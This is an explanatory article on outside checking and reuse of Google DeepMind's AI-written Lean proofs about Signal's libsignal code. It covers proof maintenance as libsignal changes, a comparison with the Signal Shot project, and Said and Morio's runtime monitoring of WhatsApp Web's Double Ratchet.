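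Engineers had already used AI to write proofs about cryptographic machine code before November 2026. In slides from May, Amazon engineers who had written all their ML-KEM proofs by hand described using Claude Opus 4.6 for work on AArch64 code for ML-KEM and its sibling ML-DSA. They had a finished proof to start from, but ML-DSA uses 23-bit numbers instead of ML-KEM's 12-bit ones, and the algorithms differ. Amazon's proofs covered individual routines, while Google DeepMind's agents had to connect 140,000 instructions to claims about what an attacker can learn.

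## Checking and reuse of the proofs since publication

Google DeepMind released its specification and proofs "to aid other formal verification work", according to the WIRED article that Schneier quotes. There is little public sign that anyone has used them that way yet. Anoni.net looked for a reproduction by other researchers but had found none by 14 November, four days after the release. A few searches of news sites, the web and the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 also found none.

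Those searches did not cover the repository's issues, forks and pull requests, the Lean community's forum, or the ePrint archive, where cryptographers post new papers. Anyone who reran the proofs would probably mention it in one of those places first, so someone may well have done it.

"Reproduction" can also mean several things, which establish different facts:

| Activity | What it could establish | Public examples found by early December |
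|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the Lean check | The published files contain complete proofs of the published theorems | None |
| Reviewing the specifications | The theorems mean what people take them to mean | Comments on the scope, but no detailed outside review |
| Reusing part of the development | The definitions or proofs are useful in another project | None |
| Applying the approach to another protocol | The method works for more than Signal | None |

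Counting forks would not resolve any of these questions, because a fork on GitHub is a copy of a repository, and its owner may be building on the proofs or may just have wanted to keep them.

### Rerunning the check and reading the definitions

Google DeepMind had already checked every proof with Lean's kernel, so a rerun would mostly catch publishing mistakes, such as a missing file. There is little reason to expect a failure, and anyone with enough computing power could expose one, which would embarrass the company.

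Fully reproducing the result requires a step outside Lean. The theorems are about a particular sequence of about 140,000 instructions, and Lean can check what these instructions do but not where they came from. To confirm that they came from Signal's code, an outsider would have to compile the same version of libsignal and get the same file. The team used the standard Rust compiler, which helps, but small differences in settings can change a compiler's output, so a mismatch would not by itself mean that anything was wrong.

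Reviewing the specifications takes much longer. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need six and a half working weeks to read the trusted base, and fewer than four had passed by 4 December. A team could divide the work, but a thorough outside review by that date would be surprising.

Ganglani reports that a thread on the technology forum Hacker News had 182 comments within about 18 hours, and that the sharpest were about the gap between what the proof covers and what the marketing implied. This criticism is useful, but much of it requires only a summary of the theorems, while a specification review has to examine the definitions. For example, a reviewer would check how the forward secrecy theorem treats Bob's delayed message 7, whose key is still on Alice's phone when the thief copies everything. If the definition counted message 7 as safe, the theorem would not describe the real protocol.

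*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* also describes AI agents proving properties of cryptographic code in Lean, but it does not reuse the Signal proofs, since it came out in September, two months before them. Its agents worked on building blocks such as ML-KEM, the hash function SHA-3 and HKDF, a key derivation function. The Signal theorems rely on assumptions about building blocks of this kind, so the two projects are complementary in principle, although neither set of proofs refers to the other's code.

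### When libsignal changes

The proofs apply to one AArch64 build, as Antipov notes, and libsignal changes quickly. A test version of Signal's desktop app from April 2026 used libsignal 0.88.1, and the proofs published in November are about 0.105.4. The middle number therefore rose by 17 in about seven months:

(105 − 88) / 7 ≈ 2.4 per month

If that pace continued, libsignal had probably advanced about two more such steps by 6 December. This estimate uses only two data points, and version numbers are a poor guide to how much the protocol code has changed. A new version might change only the code for group chats, which the theorems don't cover.

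Even so, a small change can break a proof without breaking the program. Here are two Lean functions that both double a number:

```lean
def double1 (x : Nat) : Nat := x + x
def double2 (x : Nat) : Nat := 2 * x

theorem double1_correct (x : Nat) : double1 x = x + x := rfl
theorem double2_correct (x : Nat) : double2 x = x + x := Nat.two_mul x
```

The functions always give the same answer, and the theorems make the same claim about each. But `rfl` proves the claim only for `double1`. It fails for `double2` because replacing `double2` with its definition gives 2 * x, which is not literally the same expression as x + x. That proof has to use `Nat.two_mul`, a fact from Lean's library that 2 * x equals x + x.

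Something similar happens with machine code. A new compiler might double a number by shifting its bits to the left instead of adding it to itself. Alice wouldn't notice, but a proof based on each of the old instructions in turn would no longer match the new ones.

Some changes affect more of the proofs than others. When proofs link the program to a mathematical model, and the model to the security properties, a compiler upgrade affects only the first link, and everything proved about the model remains true. A change to the protocol is more serious because the model has to change too, and a security property that held before may now fail. For instance, when Signal added SPQR in October 2025, any existing model of its ratchet became incomplete.

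VPNLab reports that Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the project "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. Somebody has to keep the proofs up to date, but searches in early December found no announcement that Signal would do so.

### Signal Shot after the release

Signal Shot, the public project to verify Signal's protocol and Rust code in Lean, is the project most likely to reuse Google DeepMind's proofs. However, the searches found only accounts of Signal Shot from before 10 November, with no information on whether it has adopted the proofs, compared them with its own work or changed its plans.

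If it does, the change should be fairly easy to see. Tegmark shows how participants coordinate through public GitHub lists of open tasks, along with a map of which functions call which and how far each one's verification has progressed.

The project also has its own definitions to compare. Braga's *PQXDH in Lean*, written for the Beneficial AI Foundation, one of Signal Shot's partners, defines Signal's current key exchange, PQXDH, and its predecessor, X3DH. It follows Bhargavan and colleagues' 2023 analysis of PQXDH.

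Braga represents Diffie-Hellman very abstractly. Private keys are numbers, public keys are elements of a group, and multiplying a public starting point P by a private key gives a public key. If Alice's private key is *a* and Bob's is *b*, they get the same secret because

*a*·(*b*·P) = (*ab*)·P = *b*·(*a*·P)

This equation doesn't depend on how a phone stores the numbers, so the definitions are short and easy to read. But someone still has to prove that real code, which splits each large number into several 64-bit parts, computes *a*·P correctly.

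The definitions also include a standard assumption, decisional Diffie-Hellman. An attacker sees P, *a*·P and *b*·P, plus one more value, which is either the shared secret (*ab*)·P or a random element *c*·P. The assumption is that no efficient attacker can tell these cases apart much better than by guessing:

Adv = | Pr[attacker answers "real" given (*ab*)·P] − Pr[attacker answers "real" given *c*·P] |

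Braga and Google DeepMind both have computational proofs about PQXDH. Their theorems aren't necessarily interchangeable, because they may differ in which keys the attacker can steal or in how they define a session. Braga's formalization covers only the key exchange, while Google DeepMind's proofs continue through the Triple Ratchet.

The two projects differ most in how they connect the protocol to the program. For a session state *s* and an incoming message *m*, the equations they need look roughly like this:

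Signal Shot: RustFunction(*s*, *m*) = ModelA(*s*, *m*)

Google DeepMind: Run(code, bytes of *s*, bytes of *m*) = bytes of ModelB(*s*, *m*)

Even if both equations are true, the proofs support each other only where ModelA and ModelB describe the same behaviour. If the models contradicted each other, at least one team would have misunderstood the protocol or left something out.

Neither approach makes the other redundant. Google DeepMind's proofs don't rely on the compiler, but a proof about Rust source code can apply to both a phone and an Intel laptop, and it remains valid after a compiler upgrade as long as the source and its meaning stay the same. This is a considerable advantage for a library that changes a couple of times a month and runs on many kinds of device.

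In its June slides, the Lean FRO argues for compact proofs, partly because they make better training data for AI provers. Google DeepMind's proofs are not compact. They run to 6.5 million lines, which could make them less attractive as a starting point for people who intend to maintain what they adopt.

### WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger

VPNLab's sources include a 9to5Mac article headlined "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". The part about WhatsApp is wrong, since the team did not examine WhatsApp's software.

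WIRED, in a passage Schneier quotes, more carefully describes the work as "further independent validation of the cryptography" behind Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp. That is fair for the protocol's design, because a proof that the design is secure helps everyone who follows it. But the new part of Google DeepMind's work is about a particular program, and WhatsApp runs a different one.

WhatsApp does not publish its source code, so it is hard to tell from outside how large the differences are. Said and Morio instead observed the program as it ran. They tested the November 2025 version of WhatsApp Web, which runs in a browser, and the April 2026 version of Signal Desktop.

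To record what WhatsApp Web was doing, they used the developer tools built into the Chrome browser. They wrapped its cryptographic functions so that each call left a record of the function, its inputs and its result. They also captured the messages going to and from the network. Each record has the form

⟨h(x), y⟩

which means that the program applied the function h to x and got y.

They then wrote rules for what the program may do at each point. A simple one is

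[Start(x)] → [Next(h(x))]

If the current state contains Start(x) and the program computes the hash of x, the rule replaces Start(x) with Next, along with the result. SpecMon, the monitoring program, compares each record with the rules. When several rules could fit a record, it keeps all the possibilities until later records eliminate some. When no rule fits, it reports a violation.

The Double Ratchet shows why this is useful. In a simplified model, a rule might take Alice's chain key *ck* and produce a new chain key and a message key:

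[Chain(*ck*)] → [Chain(KDF₁(*ck*)), MessageKey(KDF₂(*ck*))]

The rule uses up the old chain key. If the program later derived another message key from *ck*, no rule would allow it, and SpecMon would report a violation.

Real messages are strings of bytes, so the researchers also had to describe their layout, such as a fixed marker followed by a 32-byte key, a length and the encrypted text. They had no earlier model to start from for WhatsApp Web. Writing one, instrumenting the app and running the experiments took three person-weeks.

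Said and Morio found previously undocumented differences between Signal's and WhatsApp's implementations of the Double Ratchet, which is a large part of what Google DeepMind's theorems cover. WhatsApp uses a fork of libsignal, a copy that its developers have changed separately. If the theorems apply to Signal's own phone apps only when the apps run the protocol code unchanged, they don't apply to a fork whose ratchet behaves differently.

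The differences are not necessarily flaws. Said and Morio proved authentication and the secrecy of the first key for WhatsApp Web, as they did for Signal. But those proofs concern the start of a conversation, so they don't show whether WhatsApp's changes to the ratchet make later messages less safe. Only their Signal analysis included an attacker who can break Diffie-Hellman, so they have no comparable result for WhatsApp Web against a quantum computer.

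Their method also assumes that the app may have bugs but isn't malicious. A malicious app could hide its behaviour from the monitor. The study therefore can't rule out a deliberate back door in WhatsApp, and the researchers don't claim it does.

The link between the WhatsApp model and the real program is also based on recorded runs of one browser version, which was a year old when the Signal proofs came out. Google DeepMind's theorems, by contrast, hold for every input within their scope.

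Said and Morio did not monitor Google Messages or Facebook Messenger. Google owns Google Messages, so its researchers could presumably inspect that code without the difficulties outsiders face with WhatsApp, but the published theorems cover only libsignal. Said and Morio have released their tools and models, which they say can help others extract models from more Signal-based apps.
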